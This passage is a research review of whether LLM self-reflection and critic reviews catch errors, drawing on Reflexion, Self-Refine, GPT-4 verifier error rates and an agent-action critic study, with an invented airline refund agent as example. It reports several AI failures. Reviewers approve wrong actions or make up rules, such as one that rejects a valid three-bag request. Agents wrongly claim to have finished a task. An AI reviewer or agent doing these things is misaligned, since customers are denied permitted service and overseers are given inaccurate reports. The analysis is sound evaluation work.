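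Comparing reflection with a simple retry is easy to forget, and it can remove much of reflection's apparent benefit. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports that the pass rate of eight models rose by about 22 percentage points after they reflected on a failed attempt. But the "Retry" condition, which gave no instructions on how to reflect, did about as well as two of the reflection prompts. A prompt that asked for an explanation had the largest average gain, though the difference wasn't significant in six of the eight models. The models also repeated their original type of failure more often than expected by chance.

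*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when reflection should beat independent attempts. It treats a solution as a chain of *n* steps. If the model chooses each step correctly with probability *p*, a fresh attempt succeeds with probability *pⁿ*, which is 1.5% for 40 steps at 90% each. A reflection that finds the first wrong step rules out every solution that begins with the same steps up to and including that one. The number of attempts needed then grows polynomially with *n* instead of exponentially.

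Finding a late error rules out far less than finding an early one. In the paper's model, if reflections identify only errors in the second half of a chain of *n* steps, the chance of a correct first step doesn't improve during the first 2^(*n*/2) attempts, or about a million for 40 steps. The proof depends on simplifying assumptions about how reflections change later attempts, but it suggests why an agent that misread a booking at the start gains little from a review that corrects only its last call.

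### Experiments on agents and reasoning models

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) comes closest to running the full set of tests on an agent. The agent has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a message reports that a file's lock has changed without giving its new state, so the agent must work this out from the history. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before each command, 1.4–2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 22.8% when it didn't reason.

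The researchers then took saved conversations and replaced the reasoning. Dots of the same length, reasoning from another run, and an accurate table of the locks all failed to reproduce the benefit. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for a history that differed in one lock, the agent acted on the inserted text even where its own history contradicted it. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered, and a false statement in a review could presumably mislead an agent in the same way. However, both models in the study were small, and they were reasoning about what to do next rather than judging a proposal.

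Old conclusions can also do harm. In 75 cases, an event locked a file after the agent had correctly noted that it was unlocked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when the researchers kept its notes and in 10 when they removed them. With the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21. A harness that reuses an earlier approval therefore needs to check that nothing relevant has changed since.

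*What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) reports a simpler deletion test on an agent that sets up engineering simulations. The agent completed 106 of 110 tasks both with and without an instruction to reflect on its files before running the solver. The paper concludes that current models already do this kind of checking unprompted. If so, removing the instruction did not remove the review. In both versions, the agent also received error messages and could make repairs. It failed only four tasks without the instruction, which left little room for improvement. The results are consistent with a true difference of up to about 5 percentage points in either direction.

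Deletion tests on reasoning models suggest that much of their reflection is redundant. Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once it had produced a few plausible answers, which saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by less than 2.9%. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reports that suppressing reflections by changing a model's internal activity cut reasoning tokens by up to 43.2% while preserving accuracy. But these are averages over many questions. An agent that makes one irreversible payment in a thousand actions might need only the review of that payment, and removing that review would barely change an average over all actions.

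A deletion test can also show which parts of a review affect the agent's decision. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models playing the board game four-in-a-row. The models wrote about possible replies several moves ahead, but removing selected paragraphs indicated that their choices depended mainly on the immediate moves they had compared. Similarly, a review that describes the later consequences of a refund may have little influence on whether the agent sends it.

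### How these tests can mislead

If the evaluator deletes a check, the agent may write it again and take the same action, so the check appears to have had no effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample the text until the deleted sentence's content stays out, count how many resamples that takes, and only then measure the sentence's effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a similar correction, which keeps only the resampled sentences that differ in meaning from the original.

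Replacement text written by the evaluator can also give poor results. Macar and colleagues found that inserting text the model hadn't written produced small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks. They recommend sampling the model's own continuations and choosing one with the desired property. The evaluator would sample many of the model's reviews of the same refund and compare runs that follow an approval with runs that follow an objection.

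The verdict and the reasons need separate tests. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-3B read its own correct working, followed by a wrong final answer that the researchers had added. The model adopted the wrong answer 69% of the time. An agent might similarly follow the word APPROVE at the end of a review and ignore the objections above it. The evaluator should therefore also run tests that swap only the verdict or only the reasons.

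Another complication is that the text of a rejected call usually stays in the conversation, where the agent can copy it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small models repeat a call that has just failed. As a placebo, the researchers replaced the record of the failed call with a record of a different call failing. This removed most of the models' tendency to repeat the original call, which suggests that they were largely copying it from the conversation. An agent that resubmits a rejected refund may also be copying, even if the review explained the error perfectly.

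An unchanged result can also have more than one explanation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the example of someone who has five apples and buys three more. The researchers change the three to seven in the model's working. The model may ignore the change and answer 8, notice the error and correct it to get 8, or use the seven and answer 12. Only the second response shows that the model checked the altered step, but its answer is the same as the first. An evaluator who plants a false approval should therefore read what the agent writes next as well as record its action.

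### Scoring five sample reviews

The table shows how five invented reviews by the airline agent score on these tests. A review scores 1 for evidence if it cites a relevant fact that is in the record, and 1 for condition if it names a real requirement that the action must meet. For effect, it scores 1 if it makes a right result more likely than a bare retry would, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it makes a right result less likely. When a review approves a sound action, the evaluator measures the effect on flawed copies of that action.

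The scores shouldn't be added together, because the third review would then get two points out of three even though it let a refund go to the wrong card.

| Review and verdict | What the tests found | Evidence | Condition | Effect | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have double-checked everything." Approves a sound cancellation. | Also approves the copy with a non-refundable fare | 0 | 0 | 0 | Empty |
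| "The fare record says refundable, so the rules allow this." Approves a sound cancellation. | Rejects the copy with a non-refundable fare | 1 | 1 | 1 | Useful, although the action didn't change |
| "Refunds must go to the card that paid, which was 4471." Approves a refund to 9038. | The money goes to the wrong card | 1 | 1 | 0 | Found the contradiction but rubber-stamped the action |
| "This refund may be risky." Rejects a refund to 9038. | The agent corrects the card, but does so just as often after "Try again" | 0 | 0 | 0 | The retry made the repair |
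| "Customers may not check three bags." Rejects a sound request for three. | No such rule exists, and the agent books two bags | 0 | 0 | −1 | Harmful |

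## What published results from reflection-style agents show

Papers on reflection-style agents usually report how many tasks the agent had solved by the end. That figure depends on the quality of the first attempts, the review and the feedback, and on any extra attempts, so readers have to infer how often the review approved something wrong. The best-known results date from 2023 and 2024 and describe GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models that developers have long since replaced, but people still cite them as evidence for and against self-review.

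### Reflexion and its self-written tests

In *Reflexion* (Shinn et al., 2023), an agent attempted a task and, if it failed, wrote a note on what went wrong and tried again with up to three of these notes in its prompt. The check for failure depended on the task. In 134 simulated household tasks, the software stopped an attempt if the agent kept getting the same response to the same action or took more than 30 actions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the software compared each answer with the correct one. On programming tasks, the agent wrote and ran up to six tests of its own.

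The household agent eventually completed 130 of the 134 tasks, and reflection improved on plain retries by 22 percentage points. But the agent reflected only after failed attempts, so this result contains no approvals to count. The programming benchmarks are closer to self-review, because the agent submits its code once the tests pass. The table shows GPT-4's results on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems.

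| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy with Reflexion | 91% | 77% |
| Passes where the code was wrong | 1.4% | 16.3% |
| Failures where the code was right | 40% | 59% |

The 1.4% and 16.3% are easy to mistake for rubber-stamp rates, but they are shares of the code that passed, not of the wrong code. The paper doesn't report a rubber-stamp rate, but its other figures imply one, because the accuracy of all solutions is a weighted average:

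accuracy = (pass rate × share of passes that are right) + (failure rate × share of failures that are right)

For MBPP, this gives a pass rate of about 85%, with wrong code that passed making up about 14% of all solutions. Since 20% of solutions were wrong, about 69% of the wrong ones passed the tests. The same calculation gives about 5% for HumanEval. Both figures assume that the published shares describe first solutions. If they describe final solutions, the rubber-stamp rates are about 52% for MBPP and 14% for HumanEval.

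The same method reviewed code strictly on one set of problems and laxly on the other. In addition, more than half of the failures it reported on MBPP were false alarms, which sent the agent back to rewrite correct code.

Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 30 alone, 26 with reflection but no tests, 30 with tests but no reflection, and 34 with both. According to them, the score dropped to 26 because the agent had no signal to stop without tests, so it had to keep editing and broke code that already worked.

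The gain from 30 to 34 problems is less certain. Even if the full method solved every problem GPT-4 solved alone, plus four more, an exact paired test would give *p* = 0.125. The eight-problem gap between reflection with and without tests is stronger evidence, and it suggests the tests mattered at least as much as the notes.

### When the reviewer says everything looks good

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, give feedback on it and revise it, for up to four rounds. The model reviews its first answer without an earlier failure or outside help to guide it. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, most of them writing tasks or improvements to code.

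The method barely improved scores on school maths. ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. One reason, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good.

The 94% figure is close to an approval rate, and together with the accuracy it sets an upper limit on the share of errors ChatGPT caught. About 25% of its first answers were wrong, but it found fault with only 6% of answers, so it caught at most 24% of its errors and approved at least 76%. It also found fault with at most 8% of its right answers. These limits assume that the 94% refers to first answers.

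Madaan and colleagues report that the maths gain grew to 5% or more when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong. ChatGPT could apparently repair some errors it hadn't noticed. But the outside source also prevented revision of right answers and gave the model extra attempts at wrong ones, so the gain doesn't measure the value of the feedback alone.

A manual check of 70 maths and code examples also suggests that the review is the weak part. When the method failed to improve an answer, the feedback had misidentified the error's location in 33% of cases and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model had misapplied good feedback in the other 6%.

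The larger gains on other tasks can arise simply because the feedback prompt states a requirement more clearly than the first prompt did. In one task, ChatGPT had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, and self-review raised the share it covered from 44% to 67%. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the feedback prompt clearly asked for all of the concepts but the first prompt did not. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, a later version of the model covered 81.8% at the first attempt, and self-review then lowered this to 75.1%. An airline that tells only its reviewer about the fare rules could see a similar gain from review, but could get it with fewer model calls by giving the rules to the agent.

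### How correct-answer labels inflate gains

In Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment, the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, because the software checked every answer against the correct one. Huang and colleagues measured how much difference this kind of checking makes, using question sets that included GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Their models answered a question, then reviewed the answer and answered again for up to two rounds. In one version the loop stopped as soon as the answer was right, while in the other the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

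| Model and questions | First answer right | With labels | Without labels, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

In every result, accuracy improves with labels and falls without them. With labels, the loop stops once an answer is right, so the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, and the damage rate is zero. Accuracy therefore can't fall below that of the first answers, however bad the reviews are. An agent in live use lacks this protection because nobody tells it which refunds are already correct.

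Labels also let an agent raise its score by guessing. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so an agent that knows its answer is wrong can pick another at random. Two different random picks from the other four options would include the correct answer half the time. Guessing this way would have raised GPT-3.5 to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with its reviews, and GPT-4 to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reached. Most or all of these gains could therefore come from the labels.

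GPT-3.5 was prompted to find problems with its answer, which may partly explain why its accuracy on CommonSenseQA collapsed without labels. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wording on other models. After one review, Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with a prompt to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify whether the answer was correct. No wording they tried raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

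In the same study, GPT-3.5 kept its first GSM8K answer 74.7% of the time, which happens to equal its final accuracy. Reading this as an approval rate would be a mistake, because it doesn't show whether the kept answers were right. Even combined with the accuracies, it doesn't show how many wrong answers the model repaired. The model changed 25.3% of its answers and lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, so the answers that went from right to wrong outnumbered those that went from wrong to right by 1.2% of all questions. The same figures could result if the model repaired no wrong answers, or if it repaired half of them and spoiled a slightly larger number of right ones.

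In their 2023 study, Huang and colleagues sorted the changed answers by whether they were right before and after, and confirmed that more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The reflections in *First Try Matters* need the same sorting. The models in the 2023 study never had to approve or reject an answer before writing the next one, so the study gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate.

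### How extra attempts reproduce the gains

Each round of review also gives the model another attempt. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated the benefit of the extra attempts from that of the criticism. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- Game of 24, which asks for a sum that combines four numbers to make 24
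- graph colouring, which asks for a way to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match
- Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle
- a disguised Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions with misleading words.

In the self-review version, GPT-4 judged each of its solutions and tried again after a rejection, for up to 15 rounds. In the second version, an ordinary program that makes no mistakes judged the solutions and told GPT-4 the first error it found. The third version gave no criticism. GPT-4 received the original prompt again each time, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the program accepted a solution or GPT-4 had made 15 attempts.

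| Problems | One attempt | Self-review | Program names the first error | Same prompt again, program decides when to stop | Most common of 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 42% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 4% |

On graph colouring and the disguised puzzle, repeating the prompt did as well as explaining the errors. On Game of 24, it took 25 attempts to do as well, solving 42% of the puzzles. Repeating the prompt works because each attempt is another chance to succeed. If each attempt at a puzzle had an independent 5% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 54% of the puzzles. GPT-4 solved fewer because some puzzles were much harder for it than others.

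The extra attempts helped only because the program could detect a correct answer. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 answers instead, accuracy barely changed. Repeating the prompt can therefore replace the written criticism only if something reliably checks the answers. An airline agent that drafts a refund 15 times still needs a way to identify which draft has the right card.

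Blocksworld is an exception that gets only brief mention in the paper's conclusions. Naming the first error solved 87% of problems there, compared with 68% for 15 repeats and 72% for 25, so the content of the criticism did help. Two other results also don't fit the explanation. In Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment, agents that retried without reflecting never solved a question they had failed at first. And human judges preferred Self-Refine's output to all four samples that ChatGPT wrote without feedback, although they were judging open-ended writing and similar tasks, where no program can check for a right answer.

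More elaborate methods can also do worse than extra attempts. Huang and colleagues tested a debate in which several copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers to GSM8K. With nine responses, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### GPT-4's error rates as a verifier

Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's verdicts directly, which most papers on reflection don't do. Their false positive rate (GPT-4 accepts a wrong solution) corresponds to the rubber-stamp rate, and their false negative rate (GPT-4 rejects a right one) corresponds to the false-alarm rate. The last column is calculated from their counts.

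| Problems | Wrong solutions approved | Right solutions rejected | All solutions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) | 6% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) | 39% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) | 1% |

GPT-4 rejected nearly every solution to the disguised puzzle, which is why the first column alone makes that look like its best result. On graph colouring, it approved 6.5% of wrong solutions and 4.2% of right ones, which is no better than rejecting at random. Its written criticisms of the colourings often mentioned connections that didn't exist.

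On ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 told valid plans from invalid ones fairly well. Its 18.6% is far below the 84% from the 2023 study of the same puzzle, which counted only the plans left when the loop stopped. However, the table contains 88 Blocksworld errors, while the paper's overall accuracy of 71.8% implies 141, so the true error rates may be higher.

GPT-4 verified answers about as well on Game of 24 as on Blocksworld, but self-review raised its Blocksworld accuracy by 15 points and left its Game of 24 accuracy unchanged. Part of the reason is that its first attempts were right less often on Game of 24. By the rates in the table, about three quarters of the first Blocksworld plans it approved would be valid. On Game of 24, where 95% of first attempts were wrong, about 70% of its first approvals would go to wrong answers, and each of those approvals would end the loop.

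### The planning gains reported in December 2025

Self-review worked much better for Bohnet and colleagues, raising Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. An outside program scored the final plans but did not help the model during the task. Accuracy would have been only slightly higher, at 91.5%, if the program had also done the reviewing.

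The conditions were favourable. The model saw 16 solved examples before it planned. The review prompt contained the formal rules of the puzzle, eight worked reviews, and instructions to go through the plan one action at a time. For each action, the model had to look up the preconditions, check that they held, and write down the resulting state. It reviewed each plan five times, and the majority verdict counted. The model could revise a rejected plan up to ten times.

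The researchers then simplified the review on 1,000 larger problems, where about 56% of first plans were valid. They removed one more element of the review in each row of the table.

| Review | Final accuracy | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, five votes | 84.6% | 14,000 |
| One verdict instead of five | 79.7% | 6,300 |
| No worked reviews | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| No rules of the puzzle | 74.4% | 5,800 |
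| No three-step procedure | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| No instruction to verify each action | 57.5% | 3,400 |

With the barest prompt, which still asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully, nearly the whole gain disappeared. The number of calls also fell, because the reviewer approved plans much sooner. Each round takes one call to plan and one to review, so the average problem took about three rounds with the rules and the procedure, and fewer than two with the barest prompt. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can make a review that does almost nothing useful by spelling out what to check.

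The paper describes wrong approvals as the most common error and wrong rejections as very rare, but it reports results mainly as final accuracy. Because an approval ends the loop, the accuracies still set a limit. Any wrong first plan that the reviewer approved must also be a wrong final plan. With *A₀* for the accuracy of first plans and *A₁* for that of final plans:

rubber-stamp rate for first proposals ≤ (1 − *A₁*) / (1 − *A₀*)

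On the smaller problems, this is 10.7% divided by 50.2%, so Gemini approved at most 21% of its wrong first plans. With the most basic prompt on the larger problems, the limit is 97%, which is too high to tell us much. The formula applies to any loop that stops at the first approval, but it is useful only when the gain is large.

These results come from models from October 2024, so they are hardly newer than the results they contradict. GPT-4o's score rose from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%, while the smaller Gemma 2 didn't improve on Blocksworld. The prompt ablations also don't separate the effect of criticism from the effect of extra attempts. Separating them would require a version in which the reviewer's verdicts still decide when to stop but the planner never sees the reviewer's comments.

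Planning puzzles also suit this kind of review unusually well, because the rules list every precondition. Many airline rules also state preconditions, such as requiring a cancelled ticket for a refund, and a reviewer could check them the same way. Judging whether a customer has really agreed to a fee is harder to break into steps.

### A critic that reviewed every action

The study closest to the airline agent appeared in October 2026. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, agents solved planning tasks one action at a time, and an invalid action ended the run at once. In one version, a separate call to the same model reviewed every action that would change the environment and every claim to have finished. Four models attempted 40 solvable tasks with and without this critic. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of runs:

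| How the run ended | No critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 37 | 31 |
| Invalid action | 107 (67%) | 105 (66%) |
| Ran out of calls | 1 (0.6%) | 24 (15%) |
| Agent stopped without reaching the goal | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 160 | 160 |

The critic hardly changed how often an invalid action ended a run, and it used 1.8 times as many tokens. Since it reviewed every action before execution, it must have approved all 105 invalid actions that ended runs.

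The last two rows suggest that the critic did have an effect, which the paper doesn't discuss. Without the critic, the agent gave up or wrongly claimed success in 15 runs; with it, no runs ended that way, but 23 more ran out of calls. The critic may have rejected premature claims of success without helping the agent complete the task. For an airline, a task that runs out of calls and goes to a human is better than one the agent wrongly reports as done.

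These totals don't give the critic's approval rate or catch rate, which also depend on how many proposals it rejected. The catch rate could be much better than the 66% suggests, because one miss is enough to end a run. If a critic catches 70% of invalid actions and the agent proposes four in a run, at least one has a 76% chance of getting through. Both rates could be calculated from the saved verdicts and a replay of the rejected actions.

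The critic also worked under worse conditions than the reviewer in Bohnet and colleagues' experiments. It had no tools to inspect the environment and saw only what the agent had already seen. Across all the agent designs tested, the agent never looked up the current state in 58% of the runs with any action. The critic's prompt asked whether the move was safe and valid but gave no procedure for checking preconditions, and most of its instructions concerned repeated actions. The 2025 ablations make a weak result from such a prompt unsurprising, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the prompt was the cause.

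The study is recent but provides little evidence about current agents. The researchers deliberately chose models without reasoning training (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash). They ran each combination once and adapted the critic from an earlier method in which it could use tools. With 40 tasks per model, a difference had to reach 22.5 percentage points to count as significant, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

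### Reflections that repeat a wrong diagnosis

An agent can also review its work after every failure without learning from it. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) reanalysed public logs of a Reflexion agent running on GPT-3.5 in the 134 household tasks. In 50 of the tasks, the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection. In 16 of those 50, at least half of the reflections after the first nearly copied an earlier one.

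Those 16 tasks produced 121 reflections, and none of them named the object the task was about. In the most extreme case, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections discussed a tomato and a microwave. The environment had restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

A reflection that leaves out the object's name isn't always a misdiagnosis, since a useful note might mention only a location, but zero out of 121 is hard to explain that way. The analysis would also get zero if it had matched reflections to the wrong tasks, so anyone who builds on it should first compare each reflection with the task description in the same log.

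The 16 tasks with repetition took 7.6 attempts on average, while the other 34 took 1.5. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because an agent that succeeds after one reflection has nothing to repeat, and each further failure creates another chance for repetition.

Dixit and colleagues tested whether the reflections caused the failures by running the 16 tasks again and erasing the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent needed only one attempt for two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory. It did not solve the other 14 within its limit of ten attempts. They conclude that the reflections were harmful in two tasks and that the other 14 were too hard.

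The paper's figures complicate this. It lists between 2 and 14 attempts to solve each of the 16 tasks in the original logs, yet counts none of the tasks as solved. If the listed numbers are right, the agent had solved 10 of the 14 "too hard" tasks within ten attempts while it still had its memory. Memory may then have helped in more tasks than it harmed, or the later runs may have differed from the original ones in some other way. Rerunning the tasks with memory, under the same conditions, would help decide between these explanations.

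The researchers also replaced the agent's own diagnosis with a list of failed actions that a program had extracted from the log. The share of reflections naming the right object rose to 86%, but the new prompt stated the task and asked for exact object names, so this increase was nearly certain. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. GPT-4o mini, using ordinary reflections, named the right object every time and solved two, so a reflection can evidently be about the right task and still not help.

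### What each kind of figure can establish

| Published figure | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end gain | Whether the whole procedure solved more tasks; in a loop that stops at the first approval, also an upper limit on the rubber-stamp rate for first proposals | Whether the gain came from the review, correct-answer labels, extra attempts or fuller instructions | Results without labels, and from plain retries with the same number of model calls |
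| Unchanged-answer share | How often the agent kept its first answer | Whether the answers it kept were right, and whether the changes were repairs or damage | Correctness of each answer before and after review |
| Verifier error rate | With both kinds of error, how well the reviewer tells right from wrong on the solutions tested | Whether the agent repairs what the reviewer rejects, and how many flawed actions get through in live use | The flaw rate in live use, the repair rate and the damage rate |
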